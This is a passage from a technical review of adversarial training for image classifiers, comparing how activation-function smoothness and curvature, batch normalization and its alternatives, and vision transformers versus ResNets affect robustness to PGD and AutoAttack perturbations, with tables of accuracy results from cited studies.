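| Softplus | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| GELU | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| SiLU | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The third row is a sharper version of Softplus, ln(1 + e^{αx})/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. The last column gives each function's curvature, which in this field means the fastest rate at which its slope changes.

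### The case against ReLU's gradients

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A tiny change in the input can switch a unit on or off, so the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the loss a short step away. Poor gradients could harm both the attack used in training and the weight updates.

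They tested this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each network trained for 100 epochs against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255, then faced a 200-step PGD attack with the same budget. To separate the two effects, they kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs but used the slope of the sharper Softplus when computing gradients. They could make this substitution for the attack, for the weight update or for both:

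| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth slope made the one-step attack stronger, lowering the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9% and that of an adversarially trained one from 48.7% to 48.0%. More computation was a poor substitute for the smooth slope. Adding a second step to the attack used to train the ReLU network raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Doubling the number of epochs reduced the training loss but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

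When Xie and colleagues used the sharper Softplus for the outputs as well as the gradients, robust accuracy rose to 38.7%. Better gradients alone therefore account for 3.9 points of the 5.7-point gain. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy, but Xie and colleagues did not measure how much of its gain came from better gradients alone.

Smooth functions such as SiLU also differ from ReLU in giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause of the improvement, Xie's team designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and x − ln(αx + 1)/α for positive ones. It reached 40.3%. But α is learned and starts at 400, where the slope already reaches 0.8 at x = 0.01. Unless α fell far during training, SmoothReLU stayed very close to ReLU, and it is unclear why such slight smoothing would add seven points.

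A test with ELU is more convincing. ELU equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope is continuous only when α = 1. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at α = 1 and fell to 33.2% at α = 2. CELU is a variant with the same range of outputs but a continuous slope at every α, and its accuracy fell by only 0.5 points between α = 1 and α = 2.

The gain from SiLU shrank as networks grew, from 9.3 points for ResNet-50 to 6.6 for ResNet-152 and 4.9 for a deeper and wider network with larger input images. The gain also depended on the dataset. When Xie's team trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack, Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU were much worse than ReLU. Their training errors were also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so these networks had trouble fitting the training data.

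### Curvature and robust overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proposed that curvature matters more than smoothness. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a ten-step attack and tested it with 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies were as follows (the curvatures come from the formulas):

| Function | Curvature | Training set, final epoch | Test set, final epoch | Test set, best checkpoint |
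|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 2.0 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish, x·tanh(Softplus(x)) | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

SiLU nearly eliminated robust overfitting. After the best checkpoint, its test accuracy fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.8 and 7.1 for ReLU. But early stopping removes most of this advantage. At the best checkpoint, ReLU led SiLU by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and matched it on CIFAR-100. SiLU narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy largely by fitting the training images less closely.

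Non-smooth functions can also have this effect. LeakyReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and k for negative ones, with a sharp corner at zero. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 shrank the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 4, while test accuracy fell by less than one point. LiSHT is smooth but overfitted more than ReLU. Curvature alone cannot explain this, because ReLU's curvature is infinite at zero. LiSHT resembles the absolute value of x, so its slope goes from −1 to 1, twice the total change in ReLU's slope. The size of the change probably matters as well as its speed.

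Singla and colleagues then varied curvature within one family, x·σ(βx), which has a curvature of β/2. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 2 points to 39, but final test accuracy also rose, from 45.2% to 50.6%. With early stopping, β = 10 beat ReLU by 0.3 points. Low curvature therefore reduced overfitting but did not produce the most robust network.

Their theoretical argument explains why one might have expected otherwise. For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀa(W₁x) with activation function a, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the image are

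$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=W_1^{\top}\operatorname{diag}\big(a''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)W_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a″ is small, the gradient changes slowly as the image changes, and an attack needs a larger perturbation to reach the decision boundary. This assumes that the gradient at the clean image and the network's lead for the correct class stay the same, but both depend on training. The formula also says little about ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner.

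### Activation functions with learned shapes

If the best curvature is unknown, the network can learn it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, trained the shape of the function together with the weights. Their main design, PSSiLU, is

$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x)=\frac{x\,\big(\sigma(\alpha x)-\beta\big)}{1-\beta}$$

The parameter α sets the curvature, and a positive β gives positive outputs for large negative inputs. The design includes both features because they had helped ordinarily trained networks against weak attacks. The whole network shares one α and one β, so the design adds only two parameters.

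They then used ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, with and without six million generated images, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Function | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| Softplus | 44.64% | 49.41% | 44.41% | 49.14% |
| Softplus, learned α | 44.48% | 56.78% | 46.68% | 60.94% |
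| SiLU | 46.78% | 54.07% | 47.51% | 55.10% |
| SiLU, learned α | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

Without generated images, learning α made SiLU slightly worse because the more flexible networks overfitted. With generated images, learning α helped in every case, and the learned functions moved towards the shape of ReLU. In WRN-28-10, fixed SiLU scored 1.5 points higher than ReLU without generated images but 4.2 points lower with them. This fits the overfitting results, since a constraint that helps when data is scarce can limit a large network when data is plentiful.

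PSSiLU needed a penalty on β to limit overfitting, and the penalty drove β to zero. The final function was a SiLU with a learned α, yet training with PSSiLU scored 3.0 points higher in ResNet-18 and 1.6 points higher in WRN-28-10 than training with that simpler function from the start. Dai and colleagues concluded that the extra parameter helped training reach a better solution. Run-to-run variation could explain part of the difference.

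### Why weight decay matters

The curvature of an activation function cannot be separated from the scale of its inputs, because

$$x\,\sigma(\beta x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\beta x)$$

Batch normalization, which usually comes just before the activation function, gives each channel a standard spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. If these scales and shifts are multiplied by β in a SiLU network, later layers can absorb the factor 1/β. A residual network with SiLU can therefore compute the same functions as one with x·σ(βx), for any nonzero β. The choice of β still affects where training starts and which solutions it tends to reach.

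Weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every training step, interferes with this. If it also applies to the scales in batch normalization, it pushes SiLU's inputs towards zero, where SiLU is nearly linear. ReLU doesn't have this problem because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number and leaves its shape unchanged.

This is a likely reason for the results of Shihua Huang and colleagues, who tuned weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU, trying 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁴. The best value differed between functions, and excluding the batch-normalization parameters from weight decay was crucial for the smooth ones. Using the best setting for each function, they compared networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Under the 100-epoch recipe, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases.

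The result changed with a longer training recipe on CIFAR-10. Smooth functions, especially SiLU, gave meaningful gains over ReLU when training used 400 epochs, larger batches and a running average of the weights. The recipes differ in several ways, so the extra epochs may not be the cause. Shihua Huang's team kept ReLU in their own block design.

Peng and colleagues replied that the correct implementation excludes batch-normalization parameters from weight decay, and that smooth functions help with that implementation. This addresses only part of the disagreement, because ReLU led under the short recipe even when each function used its best weight-decay setting.

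### Tests on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues tested five alternatives to ReLU in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with their fast one-step training method:

| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 33.12% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% |
| PReLU (LeakyReLU with a learned k) | 55.81% | 30.38% |
| SiLU, learned α | 56.38% | 33.76% |
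| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 32.22% |

SiLU's gain of 3.5 points is well outside the noise. It added almost as much to the rebuilt network, 3.2 points, so its gain barely overlaps with those from the other changes. Learning the activation function's shape brought no further benefit. With GELU, ResNet-50 also matches a vision transformer of similar size, as discussed in a later section.

Both sets of ImageNet experiments on single activation functions used one-step attacks in training. Gradient quality probably matters most with these attacks, because they have no later steps to correct their direction. As with SE, Peng and colleagues tested SiLU under multi-step training only together with their other changes.

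They also tried using fewer activation layers. Transformers have only one in each fully connected block, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network modelled on them, gained clean accuracy in ordinary training by cutting its activations from three per block to one. Under adversarial training, however, removing activations made ResNet-50 worse. Its accuracy under PGD was about 30.5% with all three ReLUs per block, but averaged 29.0% with two and 24.8% with one. The drop also depended on the ReLU's position. Removing only the first lowered accuracy by 0.25 points, while keeping only the first lowered it by more than eight. A robust network seems to need the extra nonlinearity, which fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training requires more capacity.

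### An optimum between SiLU and ReLU

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) present the most detailed recent study of curvature in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used a family of functions from *RCR-AF* (2025). The first function is ln(1 + e^{αx})/α. Multiplying its slope by x gives the second, x·σ(αx), and repeating the operation gives the third. Their curvatures are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively.

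Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three functions at every integer value of α from 1 to 50. Robust accuracy followed a different curve for each function when plotted against α, but when it was plotted against curvature, the three curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of 15 and all peaked between 4 and 10. The peak also stayed in that range for two other training methods, for WRN-28-10, and for CIFAR-100.

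With a curvature of 7, x·σ(14x) reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 54.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.2% and 51.4% for ReLU and 82.5% and 48.1% for SiLU. On CIFAR-10, standard SiLU has too little curvature and ReLU too much, which would explain many of the earlier conflicting results there. The result also fits the improvement that Singla and colleagues saw as they raised β to 10 (a curvature of 5), although their gain over ReLU was a tenth as large.

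The exact range is uncertain because Yu's team trained each network only once and used the same settings for every activation function. Tuning weight decay might have moved the peak or narrowed the lead over ReLU. They attribute the peak to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the weights alter the loss less. A measure of flatness was indeed best at curvatures between 4 and 10, but they took it from networks that were not adversarially trained.

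Two other recent comparisons are weaker evidence. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi et al., 2025) ranked eleven functions in a modified ResNet-18. ReLU came first with a fixed learning rate, at 68.0% robust accuracy, but dropped to 50.7% with a decaying one, behind Softplus at 58.9%. The only attack tested was the one-step fast gradient sign method, and the test images had added random noise, which can disrupt an attack. In *GmNet* (2025), a ResNet-18 with gating units reached 46.7% accuracy under PGD when it used GELU and 45.7% when it used ReLU.

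### Better optimization in general

Smooth functions provide some benefit even without adversarial training. When Xie and colleagues used the slope of a smooth function for weight updates in ordinary training, the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76.8% to 77.0% and its training loss fell from 1.22 to 1.18. In adversarial training, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.8, and cut the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Better optimization helps in both settings, but it seems to help more when the training task is harder.

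The 6.7-point gap between SiLU and x·σ(14x) also suggests that optimization matters, because the two networks can represent the same functions. Apart from any run-to-run noise, the gap must come from differences in training. A SiLU network could in principle close it by learning larger batch normalization scales, but it did not under the recipe Yu's team used. Larger initial scales or a different weight decay might therefore achieve some of what a new activation function does. None of these studies tested larger initial scales, and only Shihua Huang's team tuned weight decay for each activation function.

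## Batch normalization and its alternatives

How sharply SiLU bends depends on the scale of its inputs, which batch normalization sets in most convolutional networks. Several studies report that batch normalization makes networks easier to attack. But in the most direct comparison of normalization layers under adversarial training, it did about as well as the alternatives or better. The results conflict largely because some networks were trained on clean images, some on attacked images and some on a mixture.

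### Batch statistics and stored averages

For each value h in a channel, batch normalization computes

$$\tilde h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+b$$

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and b are the learned scale and shift.

In training mode, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends slightly on the others. The layer also keeps a running average of both statistics and uses these averages in evaluation mode, so an image gets the same output whatever else is in the batch.

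When batch normalization uses stored averages, it only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so a network with those constants in place of the layer could compute the same function. If batch normalization makes a trained network fragile, it must do so through its effect on the weights that training produces.

The main alternatives compute their statistics from one image at a time, so they need no stored averages. Instance normalization treats each channel separately, group normalization pools several channels, and layer normalization, the usual choice in vision transformers, pools all of them.

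### Fragile features in ordinary training

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks on clean images with and without batch normalization, then attacked them using 20-step PGD with a small budget of roughly 2/255. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, ran similar tests with a budget of 1/255. The table gives accuracy without and then with batch normalization. VGG is a stack of convolutions without skip connections, and SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits.

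| Study | Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| Galloway and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 95.6% | 49.3% → 36.4% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.6% → 76.5% | 2.2% → 0.5% |

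Batch normalization raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in every case. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes that attacked images shift the distribution of values inside the network, so the averages stored by batch normalization no longer fit. But other normalization layers also lower robust accuracy, even though they store no averages. Under an attack of Euclidean length 0.25, the ImageNet ResNet-50 of Benz and colleagues had 28.0% accuracy without normalization, 20.3% with group normalization, 19.5% with batch normalization, 17.4% with layer normalization and 13.7% with instance normalization.

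One hypothesis is that normalization helps a network learn fragile features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the budget. To test this hypothesis, ResNet-18 was trained on a dataset in which only fragile features matched the labels. With batch normalization, the network began to learn after about 25 epochs. Without it, accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing.

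In another dataset, robust features pointed to one class and fragile features to another. The network with batch normalization followed the robust features at first, with about 80% agreement, and then switched to the fragile ones. The network without it followed the robust features throughout.

Slower learning is probably not the only reason unnormalized networks are more robust, although it could contribute because fragile features come later in training. Benz's team also trained a residual network without normalization using Fixup, a choice of starting weights that keeps training stable. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as with batch normalization, but its gradients changed less when the input changed slightly, which is usually associated with greater robustness.

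These findings apply to networks trained on clean images. Adversarial training already penalizes fragile features, so batch normalization should have less effect on robustness. When Benz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 only on adversarial CIFAR-10 images, batch normalization had no effect on robust accuracy.

### A worst-case theorem

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that batch normalization can make a network extremely sensitive even when no weight matrix enlarges a perturbation. For every depth m, there are weights for which

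$$\operatorname{Lip}(F_m)\ \ge\ C\,e^{\kappa m}$$

where F_m is the network and C and κ are positive constants. The result holds even with no activation functions.

Batch normalization can push two nearly equal inputs far apart over many layers. As a rough illustration, suppose two channels are almost identical across a batch. A layer can turn them into their sum and their difference, and normalization then enlarges the tiny difference to the same size as the sum. If the channels were exactly identical, there would be no difference to enlarge.

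The theorem is about specially constructed pairs of inputs. In simulations by Soleymani and colleagues, the sensitivity of these pairs grew exponentially with depth, while that of random nearby pairs stayed almost flat. The proof also assumes that the input is a whole batch whose statistics are recomputed, whereas an attacker usually changes one image, which the network normalizes with stored averages.

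Soleymani's team also tested a pretrained ResNet-56 with batch normalization on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Noise that only strengthened or weakened patterns already in the image did much less harm than equally strong noise that added new ones. This fits their theory, but the test didn't vary the normalization, so the difference could have another cause.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that removing batch normalization made networks more robust but harder to train and noticeably less accurate on clean test images. It proposes limiting how much each convolution and its batch normalization layer can together amplify a signal. A limit on the convolution alone may achieve little, because the normalization layer can scale the signal back up.

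### Mixing clean and attacked images

Some forms of adversarial training use both clean and attacked images to preserve clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that batch normalization can fail badly in this setting. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and tested it with a 2,000-step PGD attack. The results look high for such a large budget because the attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, and targeted attacks like this are much easier to resist than attacks that can cause any error.

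A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had a robust accuracy of 20.9%. Removing the clean images from training raised it to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille argued that the two kinds of image come from different distributions, so a single batch normalization mean and variance fits neither.

The remedy, called mixture or dual batch normalization, gives the network two sets of normalization layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. All other weights are shared. With the layers for attacked images, the network reached 38.3% robust accuracy despite training on both kinds of images. Replacing batch normalization with group normalization gave similar robust accuracy, 39.0%, and raised clean accuracy to 67.5%, compared with 64.4% for the dual network and 62.3% for training on attacked images alone.

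The dual design comes from AdvProp, a method in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) that uses attacked images to improve clean accuracy. AdvProp therefore uses the clean branch at test time. Xie and Yuille's clean branch reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% from ordinary training.

When a classifier is in use, there is no way to determine which batch normalization branch an image needs. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Chenshuang Zhang, Chaoning Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested each branch on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The clean branch had 94.9% clean accuracy but only 0.1% under AutoAttack, while the other branch had 82.8% and 46.2%. Neither branch achieves both 94.9% clean accuracy and 46.2% under AutoAttack, so presenting those two figures as one classifier's results would be misleading.

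### Statistics or learned scales

Dual batch normalization separates two things at once: the statistics (μ and σ²) and the learned scale and shift (γ and b). Chenshuang Zhang's team separated them one at a time in a ResNet-18 trained on both kinds of CIFAR-10 image. The table gives results for the attacked-image branch, where there is one:

| Separate for clean and attacked images | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | 10-step PGD, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
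|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scale and shift only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Using separate scales and shifts for clean and attacked images is enough to produce the effect at either perturbation budget, 8/255 or 16/255. Using separate statistics produces most of the effect at 8/255 but less than half of it at 16/255, so incompatible statistics cannot be the main problem at the larger budget. Normalizing attacked images with statistics from clean ones also left the network about as robust.

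Xie and Yuille supported their explanation with a plot showing that the two branches stored very different statistics. But the branches also had different scales and shifts, which alter the values reaching later layers. When Zhang's team passed both kinds of image through the same scales and shifts, the statistics nearly matched.

The top row of the table also shows a typical sign of gradient masking, with accuracy dropping from 49.75% under PGD to 7.03% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille had reported that mixed training with ordinary batch normalization was safe on small datasets and at smaller budgets, but it would have looked safe here too if tested only with PGD. In their ImageNet tests, cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 10 lowered the mixed network's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 3.2%. With dual normalization, the same change lowered it only from 38.3% to 32.8%.

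Chenshuang Zhang's team propose that mixed training gives a network two conflicting tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and that separate parameters relieve the conflict. Separate final layers also helped, though less, reaching 16.5% under AutoAttack at 16/255. An extra loss term that pulls together the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version helped too. With that term, a network with ordinary batch normalization reached 23.6% under AutoAttack and 68.9% clean accuracy, both higher than with dual normalization. TRADES has a similar term, which may be why it works with ordinary batch normalization even though its loss uses clean images.

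*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) also found that separate scales and shifts were enough. In its tests, however, robustness collapsed without separate layers for every type of normalization, whereas Xie and Yuille's network with shared group normalization stayed robust. The strength of the training attack mattered a lot in mixed training, so differences in strength could explain the conflict.

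Batch normalization's scales and shifts have a large effect on adversarial robustness, although they typically make up less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters (Vlaar, 2025, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*). In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially trained only the normalization layers of a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on clean images, and the network became moderately robust. The same procedure failed when the other weights were random.

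It also failed on ImageNet at the larger budget, where Xie and Yuille got 0% robust accuracy. The reverse worked much better. Retraining only the normalization layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Filters learned from attacked images evidently work on clean images too, but those learned from clean images may be too fragile to make robust by retraining the normalization layers alone.

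### The mode used for attacks during training

Generating an attack takes several passes through the network, and the programmer has to choose whether batch normalization runs in training or evaluation mode during them. In training mode, changing one image alters the statistics for the whole batch, so the perturbations partly exploit an effect that disappears at test time. Each pass may also update the running averages with statistics from unfinished attacks.

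When batch normalization is in evaluation mode, the attack is computed against a fixed function, as it would be at test time. But if the weight update then uses batch statistics, the network trains on perturbations designed for a slightly different function. The two functions converge only if the batch statistics approach the stored averages.

In Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, the means matched by the end of training, but the variances in some channels did not. Using stored averages for the last ten epochs raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% with attacked images alone, and from 38.3% to 39.9% with dual normalization, without extra computation. This shows that the mismatch matters, but does not separate its effect on the attacks from its effect on the weight updates.

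### Training without normalization layers

Haotao Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed the normalization layers altogether. Their method, NoFrost, uses a residual network that standardizes its weights instead of its activations:

$$\hat W_{ij}=\gamma\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt N}$$

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the N weights that feed output i, and γ is a fixed number. This keeps the signal strength steady without using batch statistics, so the network behaves the same in training and testing.

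They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one. NoFrost and the "mixed" baseline both gave equal weight to clean and attacked images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | AutoAttack (two of its four attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only, batch normalization | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Mixed, batch normalization | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
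| TRADES, batch normalization | 49.25% | 14.80% | 6.66% |
| Mixed, no normalization (NoFrost) | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost raised clean accuracy by almost 15 points over the mixed baseline. It raised robustness by 8.9 points under PGD but only 3.1 under the stronger test. In the smaller ResNet-26, it gained 1.3 points under the stronger test, about ten times the spread between its runs. Instance normalization helped less in that network, with 56.8% clean accuracy compared with 52.7% for batch normalization and 70.1% for NoFrost.

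NoFrost also did better than dual normalization. Haotao Wang's team blended the two branches of a dual ResNet-26 in different proportions. When the blend was about as robust as NoFrost, its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

The baselines could have been more favourable to batch normalization. Batch normalization was already known to fail in mixed training with a plain loss, and the comparison does not include training on attacked images alone. The TRADES weight was 1, while experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly use 5 or 6. NoFrost is a good way to train on mixed data, but these results do not show that removing normalization helps adversarial training in general.

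### Batch normalization against other layers

Shihua Huang and colleagues compared normalization layers using TRADES as their default loss, with three runs for each layer:

| Layer | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 85.11% | 51.43% | 25.35% | 42.09% | 16.25% |
| Group | 85.28% | 51.23% | 25.09% | 30.99% | 13.01% |
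| Instance | 85.34% | 49.34% | 22.68% | 17.25% | 8.18% |

Batch and group normalization are practically tied on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, batch normalization leads by 3.2 points under AutoAttack and by 11 points on clean images. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy is 39% for batch normalization, 42% for group normalization and 47% for instance normalization. The networks with the other layers were no more fragile but had learned less, perhaps because the training settings suited batch normalization best. Shihua Huang's team also rank batch normalization above layer normalization, but the conference supplement gives no figures for the latter.

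These results are compatible with the case against batch normalization. Batch normalization helps a network learn fragile features, which make it easier to attack after ordinary training. Adversarial training discourages these features, leaving mostly the benefit of easier optimization. TRADES also penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, which seems to prevent the failure seen in plain mixed training.

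Shihua Huang's team did not test a network without normalization, so their ranking does not contradict NoFrost. A fair test would train networks with and without normalization on attacked images alone, and again with a well-tuned TRADES weight. Until someone runs that test, batch normalization is a reasonable default for convolutional networks trained in either of those ways. Plain mixed training needs separate scales and shifts or a network without normalization layers.

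## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

A standard vision transformer differs from a ResNet in most of the parts covered so far. It uses attention instead of convolutions, layer normalization instead of batch normalization, GELU instead of ReLU, and a stem that cuts the image into separate patches. Researchers also train the two types differently. If one type is more robust, any of these differences could be the cause.

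### Early claims and a matched test

In 2021, several groups reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these comparisons were uneven. A typical comparison was between a ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and a ViT-B, with about 86 million. The two networks also differed in training data, number of epochs and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping them or blending two together).

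Bai's team compared ResNet-50 with a closer match, DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, both networks had a clean accuracy of about 77%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, DeiT-S was 22.1% accurate and ResNet-50 was 17.8% accurate. At the usual budget of 4/255, both fell to zero. The transformer's advantage without adversarial training was far too small to replace that training.

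Bai and colleagues then trained both networks against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared once the ResNet used the same activation function. Training with a one-step attack probably enlarged the activation function's effect. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured 33.2% robust accuracy for a published ResNet-50 trained with three attack steps.

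The tie holds only for the kind of perturbation used in training. Singh and colleagues also tested the GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S against perturbations limited by their Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) or by the sum of their absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). DeiT-S had 41.4% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 21.8% under the ℓ1 attack, compared with 18.2% and 3.9% for ResNet-50. Training used different optimizers and augmentation for the two networks, so attention is not the only possible cause of these differences.

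Augmentation mattered in another of Bai's tests, which pasted small adversarial patches onto images. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with two of the transformer's augmentations. DeiT-S still did better on naturally unusual or corrupted images, and Bai's team credited this lead to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes that explanation and identifies several other parts of the transformer design that help.

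### Why transformers are harder to train

A convolution has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn both from data, so it overfits more easily. The usual remedy is strong augmentation, but attacks on strongly augmented images can make the training task too hard. In the first attempt by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. It reached about 44% when they increased augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs.

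Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe also prevented the collapse but lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. That recipe has no strong augmentation and uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights. Transformers usually need an optimizer such as AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. ResNet-50, however, collapsed with AdamW. A shared recipe would therefore have favoured one of the architectures.

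Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, studied the smaller datasets CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Starting from random weights, their ViT-B correctly classified only about 30% of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so its main problem was underfitting. Pretraining on clean ImageNet images raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points on average, but a pretraining set more than ten times larger brought no further gain. Any comparison between architectures therefore also depends on pretraining, which a later section discusses using the 40 pretrained models in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

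ViT-B also needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used for each weight update. Without clipping, the gradients exploded at the start of training and accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as random guessing. With clipping, ViT-B reached 48.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

Mo and colleagues added two ways of weakening the attack early in training. One randomly blocks the gradient through the attention layers when the attack is computed, and the other removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. Both fade out over a warm-up period, the first 5 to 20 epochs. Together they raised ViT-B from 49.1% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10, and ConViT-B, a transformer with some convolution-like attention, from 34.2% to 49.3%. ConViT-B's training seems to have been failing without these changes. ViT-B's small gain may partly reflect tuning, because Mo's team searched for the best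 warm-up length for each network.

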